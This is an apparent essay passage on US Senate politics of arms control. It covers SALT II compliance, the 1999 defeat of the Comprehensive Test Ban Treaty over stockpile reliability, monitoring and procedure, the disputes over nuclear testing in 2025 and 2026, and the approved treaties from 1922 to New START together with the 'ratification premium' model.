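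The Byrd Center's *Senator Byrd and the SALT II Treaty* says both countries honoured the agreement until it expired in 1985, and American forces stayed within its limits for most of another year. In 1985 Reagan retired an older missile submarine so that a new Trident submarine would not push the United States over the treaty's limit of 1,200 MIRVed missiles. In May 1986 he announced that the treaty would no longer guide American decisions, citing Soviet violations. That November the Air Force put its 131st B-52 with long-range cruise missiles into service, taking the United States above the treaty's 1,320 ceiling.

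## The Senate's rejection of the test ban in 1999

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) set no numerical ceilings. Its central rule forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", and it applies equally to the United States, Russia, China and countries that have never had nuclear weapons. The Senate nevertheless rejected the treaty on 13 October 1999, by 51 votes to 48. Henry Jackson had objected in 1972 to a lower American limit, but opponents of the CTBT argued that an identical rule would hurt the United States more than its rivals. Supporters expected the reverse, because the United States was far ahead and a ban would make it hard for anyone else to catch up.

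### What the treaty bans

A nuclear test's yield is the energy it releases, measured in tons of TNT. President Bill Clinton announced on 11 August 1995 that the United States would support a "zero yield" standard, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and U.S. Nuclear Disarmament*. Under this standard, a laboratory may set off ordinary explosives around plutonium as long as no self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction begins. American negotiators had earlier wanted to permit some very small nuclear tests and an easy exit after ten years, but other governments opposed both. The treaty that reached the Senate therefore banned nuclear tests of any size and had no end date. A country can leave only by declaring that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

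The United States had not tested a nuclear weapon since September 1992, the year Congress passed a moratorium. Ratification would have turned a pause that the United States could end by itself into a permanent obligation. In return, the treaty offered a worldwide network of 321 monitoring stations and a right to request inspections of suspicious sites. It takes effect only when 44 named countries with nuclear technology have all ratified it. Only 26 had done so by the day of the vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear Testing*, so American approval alone would not have brought it into force.

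### Why opponents expected unequal effects

Jon Kyl, a Republican from Arizona, organized the opposition and opened the floor debate on 8 October. His speech, in the Congressional Record (1999), began with a letter from six former Secretaries of Defense. Three of them, James Schlesinger, Melvin Laird and Donald Rumsfeld, had argued over equal numbers in the 1970s. Without mentioning numbers, the six wrote that confidence in American nuclear weapons "would inevitably decline" over the coming decades if they were not tested, making the deterrent less credible.

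Kyl explained that an American warhead has thousands of parts, some of them radioactive, and that the materials change as they decay. Designers had expected a weapon to last about 20 years. Until 1992 the country had rarely needed to know how weapons aged beyond that, because it kept replacing old designs with new ones. A test ban would rule out new designs, so the laboratories would have to maintain old warheads and remake their parts. But environmental rules now banned some of the original chemicals, and some of the records were incomplete. Schlesinger had told the Senate that one laboratory expected the plutonium cores in some weapons to last 35 years, and many were already about 30 years old.

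Kyl also argued that a ban would leave American warheads less safe than they could be. Only one of the nine types in the stockpile had all six available safety features, such as explosives that do not go off when dropped, and one type had none. Engineers would need tests to confirm that a weapon still worked after they added the missing features. Kyl and Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, embarrassed Secretary of Defense William Cohen by quoting his statements from 1993, when he was a Republican senator and opposed a halt to testing for this reason.

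If this was right, the ban would be hardest on the country with the most elaborate weapons and easiest on countries building their first. George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, had told the Senate in 1997 that a country could build a bulky first-generation bomb without a nuclear test. The United States had dropped the Hiroshima bomb without first testing its design.

The opponents' other main argument was that the United States would obey a stricter rule than everyone else. The treaty does not define "nuclear explosion". John Holum, a senior State Department official, had admitted in June that American negotiators chose not to seek a definition, because agreeing on one would have been extremely difficult and possibly counterproductive. Kyl thought another government might therefore allow itself hydronuclear tests, in which a chain reaction begins but releases very little energy,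 sometimes less than that of four pounds of ordinary explosive. Scientists can still learn about weapon physics from such tests. If caught, that government could reply that earlier drafts of the treaty had permitted small experiments.

Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia National Laboratories, shared this worry. According to International Information Programs, a US government news service, he told the Armed Services Committee on 7 October that some countries seemed to think they could do things that the United States, holding to "absolute zero" yield, would not. He said the United States would be at "an intolerable disadvantage" if other countries tested up to the limit of what monitors could detect.

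Kyl did not think that American restraint would persuade other countries to stop testing. He pointed out that France, China, India and Pakistan had all tested since the American moratorium began. He also listed Russia, relying on disputed intelligence; Moscow has acknowledged no test since 1990. He cited a warning from John Nuckolls, a former director of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, that espionage becomes easier "when U.S. progress is frozen". Rivals can catch up more easily with a country whose technology has stopped advancing.

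### Why supporters thought a freeze would help the leader

Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania, one of the few Republicans who supported the treaty, answered Kyl the same morning. He admitted that the monitoring and the upkeep of old weapons were both imperfect. According to the Congressional Record, he said the choice was whether the country gained by "relying on our superiority today and stopping other nations from achieving superiority".

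The United States did have this superiority. Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York put the number of American tests at 1,030. The Soviet Union had carried out 715 and China 45. Past tests remain useful after testing stops because scientists can check computer models of warheads against the results. The United States had the most test results and the best computers. Bob Kerrey of Nebraska told the Senate on 12 October that other nuclear powers would need tests to make the advances in yield and miniaturization that the United States had already made. According to the Congressional Record, he said the country should ratify the treaty "to maintain our existing nuclear edge".

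In the same speech, Specter recalled Robert McNamara's confidence that the Soviets could never catch up, and said that they had caught up and gone ahead. Jackson had likewise argued in 1972 that the American lead in MIRVs could be lost, and had concluded that no permanent treaty should depend on a technological lead. Specter concluded instead that the United States should stop the competition while it was winning. Both men could be right, because SALT I had frozen launchers, where the Soviets were ahead, whereas the test ban would freeze testing, where the United States had the advantage.

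Senators who argued that the treaty would lock in American superiority also gave India and China a reason not to ratify it. India had refused to sign in 1996, partly because the established nuclear powers would keep their weapons and all they had learned from testing. Moynihan, a former ambassador to India, expected the resentment to be worse if the Senate rejected the treaty. People in New Delhi and Islamabad would then say that the Americans, after 1,030 tests of their own, wanted to keep the freedom to test while denying it to others. A press comment that Cirincione (1999) collected after the vote used Specter's reasoning to warn that rejection could erode the American lead by encouraging Russia and others to test at low yields.

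Whether a freeze would help the United States therefore depended on whether American weapons would keep working without tests and how much rivals could learn from tests too small to detect.

### Keeping weapons without exploding them

The administration answered the first question with the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which cost about $4.5 billion a year. Each year technicians take apart a sample of every type of warhead and check for ageing. They replace or remake deteriorated parts. Scientists then use computer models, powerful lasers and subcritical experiments (explosions that stop short of a chain reaction) to judge whether the changes matter. The Secretaries of Defense and Energy report to the President every year on whether the weapons are still safe and reliable.

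Kyl supported the programme but did not want to depend on it. The Department of Energy did not expect to have all the tools until 2010. Robinson had said that computing would have to improve a hundredfold to a thousandfold. The National Ignition Facility, a giant laser meant to produce small fusion reactions, was late and over budget, and nobody knew whether it would work.

The three laboratory directors testified together on 7 October, and both sides quoted them. They said that the country was entering "uncharted waters" and that they could not guarantee success, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* (1999). When Carl Levin of Michigan pressed them, they said they supported the treaty as long as Congress fully funded the programme and adopted six safeguards Clinton had promised in 1995. Under the last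 of these, Safeguard F, the President would be prepared to withdraw if the two Secretaries could no longer vouch for an important type of warhead. The next day the directors said in a joint statement that they were confident in a fully supported programme. Joseph Biden of Delaware complained that Kyl had quoted Robinson's doubts without mentioning that he supported the treaty.

The statistics were just as easy to quote selectively. Kyl cited government reports that a third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 had needed tests to fix problems after deployment, and that in three quarters of these cases only testing had revealed the problem. Daryl Kimball, who led a coalition campaigning for the treaty, replied in the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* by citing a 1996 study by the three laboratories. It listed about 830 defects found between 1958 and 1993, and tests had revealed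 fewer than 1 percent of them.

These figures conflict less than they seem to, because Kyl counted designs while Kimball counted defects. One percent of 830 is about eight, and eight serious defects could affect a good share of a few dozen designs. But Kimball added that all but one of these discoveries involved weapons that entered the stockpile before 1970 and had since left it. That considerably weakens Kyl's point, because he was asking about weapons still in service.

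Biden also questioned how much reliability deterrence requires. The United States had about 6,000 strategic warheads, and if half failed, an enemy would still face 3,000. He found it odd that the opponents feared an untested Hiroshima-type bomb in North Korea but doubted the reliability of thousands of tested American warheads.

John Warner of Virginia, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, replied that the fallback, Safeguard F, was itself dangerous because a President who used it would be telling allies and enemies that the American deterrent might not work. Specter answered that a return to testing would send the same signal with or without a treaty. Specter was mostly right, though a country leaving the treaty would have to declare an emergency, while one that had never joined could test quietly for routine reasons.

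Later evidence has favoured the supporters on this question. In 2006 a study by the weapons laboratories, which the JASON group of independent scientists reviewed, found that most types of plutonium core should last at least a century, almost three times the figure Schlesinger had given the Senate. A National Research Council panel concluded in 2012 that the United States could maintain its weapons without explosive tests for the foreseeable future, provided it paid for the work. The weapons laboratories' fastest computer is now several hundred thousand times faster than their fastest in 1999. The National Ignition Facility achieved ignition in December 2022, about ten years later than planned. None of this shows that senators in 1999 should have known the programme would succeed, when its own directors would not promise that.

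### What monitors could detect

Kyl said that the United States could not confidently identify a nuclear test of one kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT) or less. The treaty's monitoring stations were supposed to detect larger tests, but only if the tester did not try to hide them. A government could weaken the vibrations by a factor of up to 70 by exploding its device in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. It could also tow a device out to sea and set it off anonymously.

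Kimball and other supporters replied that the tests a country could hide would not be worth much. This makes the exact sizes important:

| Yield | Why it mattered | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Less than four pounds of explosive | A hydronuclear test can release this little energy | Kyl |
| 14 tons | How large a 1,000-ton test might appear if hidden in a cavity | Kyl |
| A few hundred tons | Smaller tests reveal too little about a two-stage thermonuclear weapon | Kimball |
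| 1,000 tons | The network should detect open tests above this size | Kyl |
| 1,000 to 10,000 tons | American tests in this range had usually been enough to prove a new design | Kyl |

The disagreement was about tests with yields between a few hundred and a few thousand tons. An experienced nuclear power might learn something useful from such tests and might be able to conceal them by decoupling. Nobody seriously claimed that monitors could catch a hydronuclear test, or that a country could hide a very large explosion. Kimball wrote that the networks could together monitor tests of one ton or less, a thousandth of Kyl's figure. That was far too optimistic as a general claim, and he conceded that the very smallest tests might go undetected.

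In 2002, a panel of the National Academy of Sciences found that the network could detect open tests down to about 100 tons across most of the Northern Hemisphere, ten times better than Kyl had said. At that threshold, a perfect cavity could in theory hide a test of 7,000 tons. But the panel did not think anyone could confidently hide more than 1,000 or 2,000 tons, because it would be so hard to dig a larger cavity in secret and keep radioactive gas from leaking out. The 2012 panel added that Russia and China would probably need tests of several thousand tons to deploy strategic weapons beyond their past experience, and that monitors would probably detect these tests.

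So the supporters were right about the tests that could change the strategic balance, and the opponents were right that the treaty could not be enforced down to zero yield. Kerrey had made a similar point in the debate when he called for effective rather than absolute verification. Kyl set a much stricter standard, which almost no monitoring system could meet, because he counted any experiment that helped a country maintain its weapons as militarily significant.

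### Two years of delay and twelve days of haste

Clinton signed the treaty in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. Helms refused to take it up until Clinton also submitted changes to the ABM Treaty and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, neither of which he was ready to send. Clinton later complained that the opponents had refused to hold "a single hearing" in two years. He was exaggerating, because a subcommittee of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs held one in that period, *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and Nuclear Nonproliferation*. But the Foreign Relations Committee, which was responsible for the treaty, did not hold its *Final Review of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2000) until 7 October 1999, the day before the floor debate.

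Meanwhile, Kyl heard in the spring that the administration was planning an international conference on the treaty, and he expected a campaign for ratification to follow. He and Paul Coverdell of Georgia began quietly asking Republican senators how they would vote. *The Right Thing for Our Country*, an article by Matthew Rees in the Washington Examiner, reports that they found about 30 opponents by June, prepared briefing books over the summer and brought in experts. Schlesinger spoke to a lunch of Republican senators on 21 September and later spent half an hour with Susan Collins of Maine, who had been wavering. By the end of the month Kyl and Coverdell had 44 firm votes against the treaty, ten more than they needed.

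The Democrats didn't know this. All 45 of them had signed a letter in July demanding hearings, and in September Byron Dorgan of North Dakota threatened to hold up the Senate's other business. When Biden prepared a resolution calling for a vote by the following March, Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, unexpectedly offered to hold one within days. The Democrats negotiated a little more time and accepted on 1 October. The agreement allowed 14 hours of debate and one amendment from each party's leadership, which made it almost impossible to win over doubtful senators by attaching conditions.

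Biden and his colleagues accepted a bad offer partly because they had spent months demanding a vote and would have looked foolish refusing one. They also feared that Helms would otherwise keep the treaty in his committee until at least 2001, and they hoped that some Republicans would hesitate to vote publicly against a popular treaty. But senators told Clinton over dinner on 5 October that he was going to lose, and two days later Richard Lugar of Indiana, the Republican most likely to win over others, came out against the treaty. Its supporters then spent the week trying to cancel the vote.

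Lott would agree to postpone the vote if Clinton asked in writing and promised not to bring the treaty back during his presidency. Clinton sent the request on 11 October but did not make the promise. Biden read the Senate the letter in which Jimmy Carter had asked for a delay on SALT II, and pointed out that Clinton's letter went further. But Carter had written to a majority leader from his own party, when no vote was scheduled. In 1999 the Senate had set the date by unanimous consent, so any senator could block a change.

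Sixty-two senators, 24 of them Republicans, signed a letter asking to postpone the vote. Lott and the Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, nearly agreed on a postponement with an exception for extraordinary circumstances, but Kyl, Helms and a few others refused. Kyl had recently circulated a legal argument that a country that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose while ratification is pending. On that view, a postponed treaty would keep preventing American tests without the Senate's consent. Conservatives had seen something similar with SALT II, which two presidents observed for years without a Senate vote.

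The Democrats' last chance was to stop the Senate from returning to the treaty at all, which needed only a simple majority. Every Republican, including the four who supported the treaty, voted with Lott, and he won 55 to 45. The final result, which Voteview's *106th Congress > Senate > Vote 325* (1999) also records, followed party lines almost as closely:

| | For | Against | Present |
|---|---|---|---|
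| Democrats | 44 | 0 | 1 |
| Republicans | 4 | 50 | 0 |
| Independent | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Robert Byrd of West Virginia voted "present". The treaty needed 67 votes and fell 19 short.

### Merits, party and mismanagement

In *The Real Story*, a newspaper article published after the vote, Kyl denied that the senators who opposed the treaty had hidden motives. He wrote that they rejected it because it was bad, and that nobody had asked them to oppose it out of party loyalty. Lugar's position supports this account, since he was neither a partisan nor an isolationist and thought the treaty was not of the same quality as earlier arms agreements.

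But Rees, who admired Kyl's campaign, reports many political motives. All but one of the 17 Republican senators facing re-election in 2000 were happy to see the treaty defeated in 1999, so that it would not be an issue in their campaigns. Bob Smith of New Hampshire said on the floor that postponement would let the White House claim it had saved the treaty, and that there was "no conservative victory in that". The procedural vote was clearly a test of party loyalty, since four senators who supported the treaty voted to let it fail.

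Kimball blames the treaty's supporters as well as its opponents. Clinton never appointed anyone to lead the effort in the Senate. His staff put NATO expansion first, and then impeachment and the war in Kosovo took up most of a year. By the time Clinton, Cohen and the Secretary of State began campaigning hard, it was too late to win enough votes. Kimball also thinks many senators voted no because they believed false claims that supporters had no time to correct. That explanation assumes that better-informed senators would have agreed with him. Lugar was better informed than most and still voted no, although he too complained that the Senate had tried to do months of work in a few days.

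Kyl and Kimball both somewhat underrate the importance of the treaty's permanence. Schlesinger particularly disliked a permanent ban. A senator could think the weapons were fine in 1999, the stewardship programme would probably work and the monitors would catch most cheating, and still hesitate to promise that the country would never test again. Several opponents held nearly this position. Warner said there was "no technical urgency" to resume testing, according to International Information Programs, and George W. Bush, then running for president, opposed the treaty but supported the moratorium. A ten-year ban might have won over some of these people, though it would have been harder to persuade other countries to accept it.

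Mismanagement explains why the treaty came to a vote in October 1999, but it doesn't fully explain why so many senators opposed it. The legal scholar George Bunn, in *Senate CTBT Rejection Not The End*, estimated that only "a dozen or so" Republicans were against treaty limits on American weapons in principle. If so, a two-thirds majority was possible but would have been hard to reach. With Byrd's vote, the supporters would have had 49 and needed 18 more. Besides the four Republicans who already supported the treaty, between 20 and 24 other Republicans had signed the letter asking for delay. A slower and more careful process would have had to win over nearly all of them, and some had asked for delay only to spare the country embarrassment.

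### How far the opponents were demanding equality

Most of the opponents' case was unrelated to equality. The six former Secretaries of Defense worried about whether aging American warheads would still work under a test ban. They would have objected even if every country had obeyed the ban perfectly, or if it had bound Russia more tightly than the United States.

Robinson, by contrast, expected the United States to observe zero yield while others conducted very small tests, which would have left it with a lower limit in practice. This is Jackson's objection applied to behaviour instead of numbers. Kyl made the same complaint, but near the end of a long speech. He opened by mocking arms control in general, going back to the medieval church's attempt to ban the crossbow, and his case against the treaty began with reliability. An agreed definition of "nuclear explosion" would have met only part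 of his complaint, because he did not trust Russia or China to comply with any definition.

The people involved also divided differently over the test ban. Schlesinger and Laird, who had wanted equal totals in the 1970s, opposed it. But Paul Nitze, the best-known critic of SALT II, supported it, and so did John Glenn, who had turned against SALT II partly over verification. Ernest Hollings, who in 1972 had compared unequal limits to a bad contract, voted for it. If the demand for equality had driven the opposition, we would expect Hollings and Nitze to have opposed the test ban.

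Perhaps a fifth of the opponents' argument, then, was about equality, and that part concerned equal compliance. This is a rough estimate, but a much larger one would be hard to justify from the debate. The treaty fully met the demand for equal terms, but this won it almost no Republican votes.

### Testing "on an equal basis"

Since the vote, the United States has neither resumed nuclear testing nor ratified the treaty. George W. Bush's administration opposed the treaty but kept the testing moratorium (Nagan and Slemmens 2010). Barack Obama promised in 2009 to seek ratification but never brought the treaty to a vote. Russia ratified it in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023. Vladimir Putin said the withdrawal mirrored the position of the United States, which had signed but not ratified, and his government said it would not test unless the United States did. Nine of the 44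 required ratifications are now missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia.

On 30 October 2025, President Donald Trump announced that because of other countries' testing programmes he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". It was not clear what he meant, and the National Institute for Public Policy's *Proceedings December 2025* (2026) sets out the contradictory statements from his administration. Trump said that Russia and China were testing. His Energy Secretary said that the United States planned only "noncritical explosions", which the treaty would allow. Admiral Richard Correll, the new head of US Strategic Command, had told Congress that neither Russia nor China had conducted a nuclear explosive test. The director of the CIA, John Ratcliffe, then publicly backed the President.

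The meaning of "an equal basis" depended on what Russia and China were actually doing. If they were conducting only subcritical experiments, the United States was already their equal. If they were setting off small chain reactions, as some American officials had suspected since the 1990s, equality would mean abandoning the zero-yield standard. It could hardly mean returning to large explosions, because no country except North Korea has openly carried out a nuclear test since 1998.

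American suspicion of China had been growing for some years. The US government had complained about secrecy at the Lop Nur test site and about China's past use of containment chambers for explosions. In February 2026 the State Department accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear explosive test in June 2020. It said China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and had used decoupling to hide its activity. China denied the accusation. The head of the organization that runs the treaty's monitoring network said the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test at that time.

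The network's failure to detect a test does not settle the matter, because Kyl said it would miss a decoupled test of a few hundred tons, and the 2002 panel agreed that it might. An inspection could help, but the treaty permits inspections only once it is in force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it. If the accusation is true, Robinson was right to expect that others would not hold themselves to absolute zero. But Specter's argument still applies, because China has carried out 45 acknowledged tests to America's 1,030 and would have much more to learn if both countries resumed testing on equal terms.

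## Arms agreements the Senate approved, and what they cost

The Senate has approved most of the arms agreements it has considered. *The Ratification Premium*, a 2018 article in *World Politics* by Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, lists 15 major agreements that Washington and Moscow both signed after 1945. The Senate approved 13 of them, all but SALT II and the test ban. The table covers four of those 13 and the naval treaty of 1922, which the United States signed with Britain, Japan, France and Italy.

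| Agreement | Limits | Who was ahead | President | Senate vote | What supporters of the military got |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-Power Naval Treaty, 1922 | Equal with Britain; Japan at 60 percent | Britain in ships afloat, the US in ships being built | Warren Harding, Republican, no strong reputation on defence | 74–1 | A lower limit for Japan; no new money |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Zero for both | Soviet Union | Ronald Reagan, Republican hawk | 93–5 | Larger Soviet cuts |
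| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Soviet Union in throw-weight, the US in bomber weapons | George H. W. Bush, Republican, trusted on defence | 93–6 | Half the Soviet heavy missiles gone |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads each | The US, which could better afford its forces | George W. Bush, Republican hawk | 95–0 | The right to store warheads instead of destroying them |
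| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | The US | Barack Obama, Democrat, wanted a world without nuclear weapons | 71–26 | $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex, and assurances on missile defence |

Republican presidents signed nine of the 15 agreements on the longer list, and all nine passed. Democrats signed six and lost two. This is weaker evidence of a Republican advantage than it looks, because if the two failures had fallen at random, both would have landed on Democrats about one time in seven. The margins differ more clearly. No agreement that a Republican signed drew more than six votes against it in the Senate, while three of the four successful Democratic ones drew at least 15. (The article dates the START I vote to 1994, when the treaty took effect. The Senate actually voted in October 1992, while Bush was still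 President.)

All five agreements in the table gave the United States the same limits as its most powerful negotiating partner, so equality can't explain why one passed unanimously and another with 26 votes against it. The differences are easier to explain by looking at which country had to cut its forces to reach the common limit and whether senators trusted the President who had accepted it.

### Parity with Britain in 1922

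After the First World War, the United States could have built the world's largest navy. In 1916 Congress had authorized ten battleships and six battlecruisers, and by 1921 most of them were under construction. Britain had more of these capital ships in service, but many were ageing, and Britain owed the United States over $4 billion. If the United States had finished its programme, it would probably have overtaken the Royal Navy in modern capital ships within a few years.

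On 12 November 1921, the opening day of a naval conference in Washington, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that the United States scrap 30 capital ships, including 15 unfinished ones on which it had already spent more than $330 million. Britain would scrap 19 and Japan 17. The final treaty changed some details but kept his main idea. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each.

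The Washington Naval Treaty let Britain begin with 580,450 tons to America's 500,650 because British ships were older. The gap would close only as each country replaced its fleet over the next two decades, so the American limit would be lower for years. A senator applying the standard of Henry Jackson's 1972 amendment would have had grounds to object, but the Senate consented in March 1922 by 74 votes to 1.

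Senators gave up this naval lead easily because it depended on money they did not want to spend. In May 1921 they had voted 74 to 0 to ask the President to hold talks with Britain and Japan on reducing naval construction. Hughes had also put the most influential senator from each party on the American delegation, so Henry Cabot Lodge, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, and Oscar Underwood, the Democratic leader, had helped negotiate the treaty before it reached the Senate.

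This is good evidence against the claim that Washington never concedes parity when it could have superiority. But very few Americans expected a war with Britain. The Navy was planning for one with Japan, and the delegation insisted on a large advantage over the Japanese fleet. It knew how far it could push because American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's instructions. Some officers still thought Hughes had given away too much, since he had also agreed not to strengthen American bases in Guam and the Philippines. Captain Dudley Knox published *The Eclipse of American Sea Power* that year.

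The United States accepted an equal limit on battleships in the treaty, although it could have built the most. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, which are smaller, and the United States then built fewer of them than Britain or Japan. American negotiators demanded parity in cruisers too at Geneva in 1927 but failed to get it. Britain conceded it in London in 1930, a year after Congress authorized 15 new cruisers.

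### Equal limits that mostly cut the other side

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. To reach zero, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Reagan had proposed the idea in 1981, when the Soviets had hundreds of such missiles aimed at Europe and the Americans had not yet deployed theirs.

Some conservatives still wanted more. *Reviewing the U.S.-Soviet INF Treaty* (Ericson 1988), a Heritage Foundation paper, described Senate conditions as the "price" of consent and suggested that the Senate could, for example, declare its support for larger NATO conventional forces or forbid ratification until the Soviets had left Afghanistan. Reagan wanted no changes. The most important condition the Senate adopted came from Democrats and was unrelated to the defence budget. It required later presidents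 to interpret the treaty as the administration had explained it to the Senate.

START I halved the number of Soviet heavy missiles, which had troubled James Schlesinger and Jackson in the 1970s, from 308 to 154. It also gave both countries the same ceiling on missile throw-weight, 3,600 metric tons, which was about 46 percent below the Soviet level and well above the American one. In return for its smaller missiles, the United States got a counting rule that favoured its much larger bomber force. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead however many bombs it carried. Hardly anyone in the Senate complained about the combination of equal totals and a rule that favoured the United States.

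The Moscow Treaty required even less. It let each government choose its own mix of weapons and keep the warheads it removed, and it had no inspections of its own. Senator John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, called it "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered", as Kreps and colleagues report. His attempt to strengthen its verification failed by 50 votes to 45, and the treaty then passed without opposition. Senators who favoured deeper cuts preferred a weak treaty to none, and those who usually distrusted arms control found little to object to.

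### New START and the price of 71 votes

Obama signed New START with the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, on 8 April 2010. The treaty set equal limits, but the United States had to make nearly all the cuts. When the treaty took effect in February 2011, the United States had 882 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,800 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. Russia had 521 and 1,537, so it was already below both limits.

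Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, opposed New START partly "because it makes the United States give up more than Russia", according to Bleeding Heartland's *Senate ratifies START, passes 9/11 responders bill*. He was right about the immediate cuts. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) describes a related criticism, that Russia was likely to reduce its forces with or without an agreement. In that case, the United States was making concessions for reductions it would have gotten anyway. Supporters answered that the treaty would stop Russia from building back up and would restore inspections, which had lapsed in December 2009.

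Opponents also objected that the treaty did not count tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and are meant for use on or near a battlefield. They said Russia had ten times as many of these as the United States. They also worried that the treaty would restrict American missile defences. These complaints resembled the 1979 arguments over the Backfire bomber, and a senator could use them to accept equal numbers in principle while calling the agreement unequal.

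Obama needed Republican votes for New START and tried to win over Jon Kyl, who had led the campaign against the test ban in 1999. Kyl wanted more money for the laboratories and factories that maintain nuclear warheads. In May 2010 the administration promised these facilities $80 billion over ten years. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Approves New START* puts the increase at $10 billion, which suggests they would have received most of the $80 billion anyway.

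In the November elections, Republicans gained six Senate seats. Obama added another $4.1 billion, bringing the total to about $85 billion. On 16 November Kyl said he did not think the Senate could finish work on the treaty that year. Waiting would have meant a more Republican Senate and a second trip through committee, so Obama decided to look for votes without Kyl's help.

Two days before the vote, only a handful of Republicans had declared their support for the treaty. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Secretary of Defense both endorsed it publicly, and Obama wrote to the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, that he would deploy all four phases of a planned missile defence system in Europe. On 21 December Lamar Alexander of Tennessee came out in favour. Bob Corker, also of Tennessee, and four other Republicans quickly followed. The next day 13 Republicans voted with all 58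 Democrats and independents. With 97 senators voting, the treaty needed 65 votes and received 71.

Kyl voted no (The Washington Times, 2010), even though he had won the $85 billion. John McCain also voted no, after the Senate had accepted his missile defence amendment. The concessions may have persuaded Corker and others, but not the senators who had asked for them. Some of Obama's promises also did not hold. In 2013 his administration cancelled the fourth phase of the European missile defence system.

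One senator who supported New START argued that the spending helped both sides. In a speech during the debate, the senator said the review had produced explicit commitments on modernizing nuclear forces from the President and from members of Congress who control spending. The senator thought that agreement would be harder to maintain without the treaty. The United States has since begun replacing its land-based missiles, submarines and bombers at a cost far above $85 billion. Most of that spending can't be attributed to New START, because the old weapons were wearing out.

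### Why a dove pays more than a hawk

Kreps and colleagues try to explain why the Moscow Treaty passed the Senate much more easily than New START, although their terms were similar. They think the reason is what senators can learn from a President's willingness to sign.

Their model starts with how much a politician wants to spend on defence. If the country spends a share *m* of its resources on the military and its rival's military effort is *r*, a politician's satisfaction is:

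(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *r*)

The first part is what remains for everything else. The second is the country's share of whatever the two countries are competing for, multiplied by *g*, which measures how much the politician values that share. Hawks have a higher *g* than doves.

Suppose the rival spends 10 percent and the United States spends 15 percent. A hawk with a *g* of 0.9 would ideally spend 20 percent, and a dove with a *g* of 0.4 would spend 10 percent. The dove would therefore cut spending even if the rival cut nothing. The hawk would refuse to cut alone but would accept a treaty that reduced both sides' spending in proportion, because the country would keep its relative strength for less money.

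The President knows whether the rival is likely to comply with a treaty, while most senators do not. If a hawk signs, senators can infer that he expects compliance. If a dove signs, they learn very little, because he might want the cuts whether or not he expects compliance. So they look to a colleague who has seen the intelligence and is known to be tough, whom "The Ratification Premium" calls an endorser. The endorser usually wants smaller cuts than the President does and can ask for a concession in return for supporting the treaty. This concession, the ratification premium, might be more spending on weapons the treaty does not cover.

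Other senators have reason to trust a hawkish expert's endorsement even if the President made concessions to get it. The expert would demand much more to support a treaty that he expected the rival to break. If he settles for moderate concessions, his colleagues can infer that he thinks the treaty is reasonably safe.

The paper tests its model by comparing SALT I with SALT II and the Moscow Treaty with New START, using archives, interviews and estimates of each senator's ideology based on past votes. It concludes that dovish presidents can get treaties through the Senate if they make large enough concessions. Nixon and George W. Bush conceded little. Obama agreed to fund nuclear modernization, and Jimmy Carter was close to a deal with Sam Nunn on defence spending before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

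The evidence fits the theory reasonably well, but four cases leave a lot of room for other explanations. Nixon did make concessions, agreeing to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber when the Joint Chiefs asked. The paper treats these as minor because he wanted the weapons anyway. That is sensible, but it makes the premium depend on what a President privately wanted, which is hard to measure. By the paper's estimates, Nunn was slightly to the left of the senator whose vote would have decided SALT II, so he was not quite the hawkish endorser the model describes. And between 2003 and 2010, Russia fought a war with Georgia and the two American parties moved further apart.

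Party loyalty could explain much of the pattern without any inference about intelligence. During the 1972 summit, Nixon's aide Alexander Haig warned that the President would have trouble with the Republican right, but added that "they have nowhere else to go". To stop a Republican President's treaty, conservative Republicans must attack their own leader, while opposing a Democrat's treaty can help their party. The authors acknowledge that hawkishness and partisanship have the same effect in their model and are hard to tell apart. Either way, they expect polarization to increase what Democratic presidents must concede to win approval, and to tempt them to use executive agreements instead of treaties.

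Voters seem to put little pressure on senators over the details of arms agreements. In a December 2010 Pew survey, most Americans supported New START, but 83 percent had heard little or nothing about it. Voters may still care who makes the agreement. In a survey experiment published in 2019, Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks asked Americans about a hypothetical dispute with China and found that conciliation did less political damage to a hawkish president than to a dovish one. The experiment did not test how people respond to equal or unequal weapons limits.

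### Equality with two rivals

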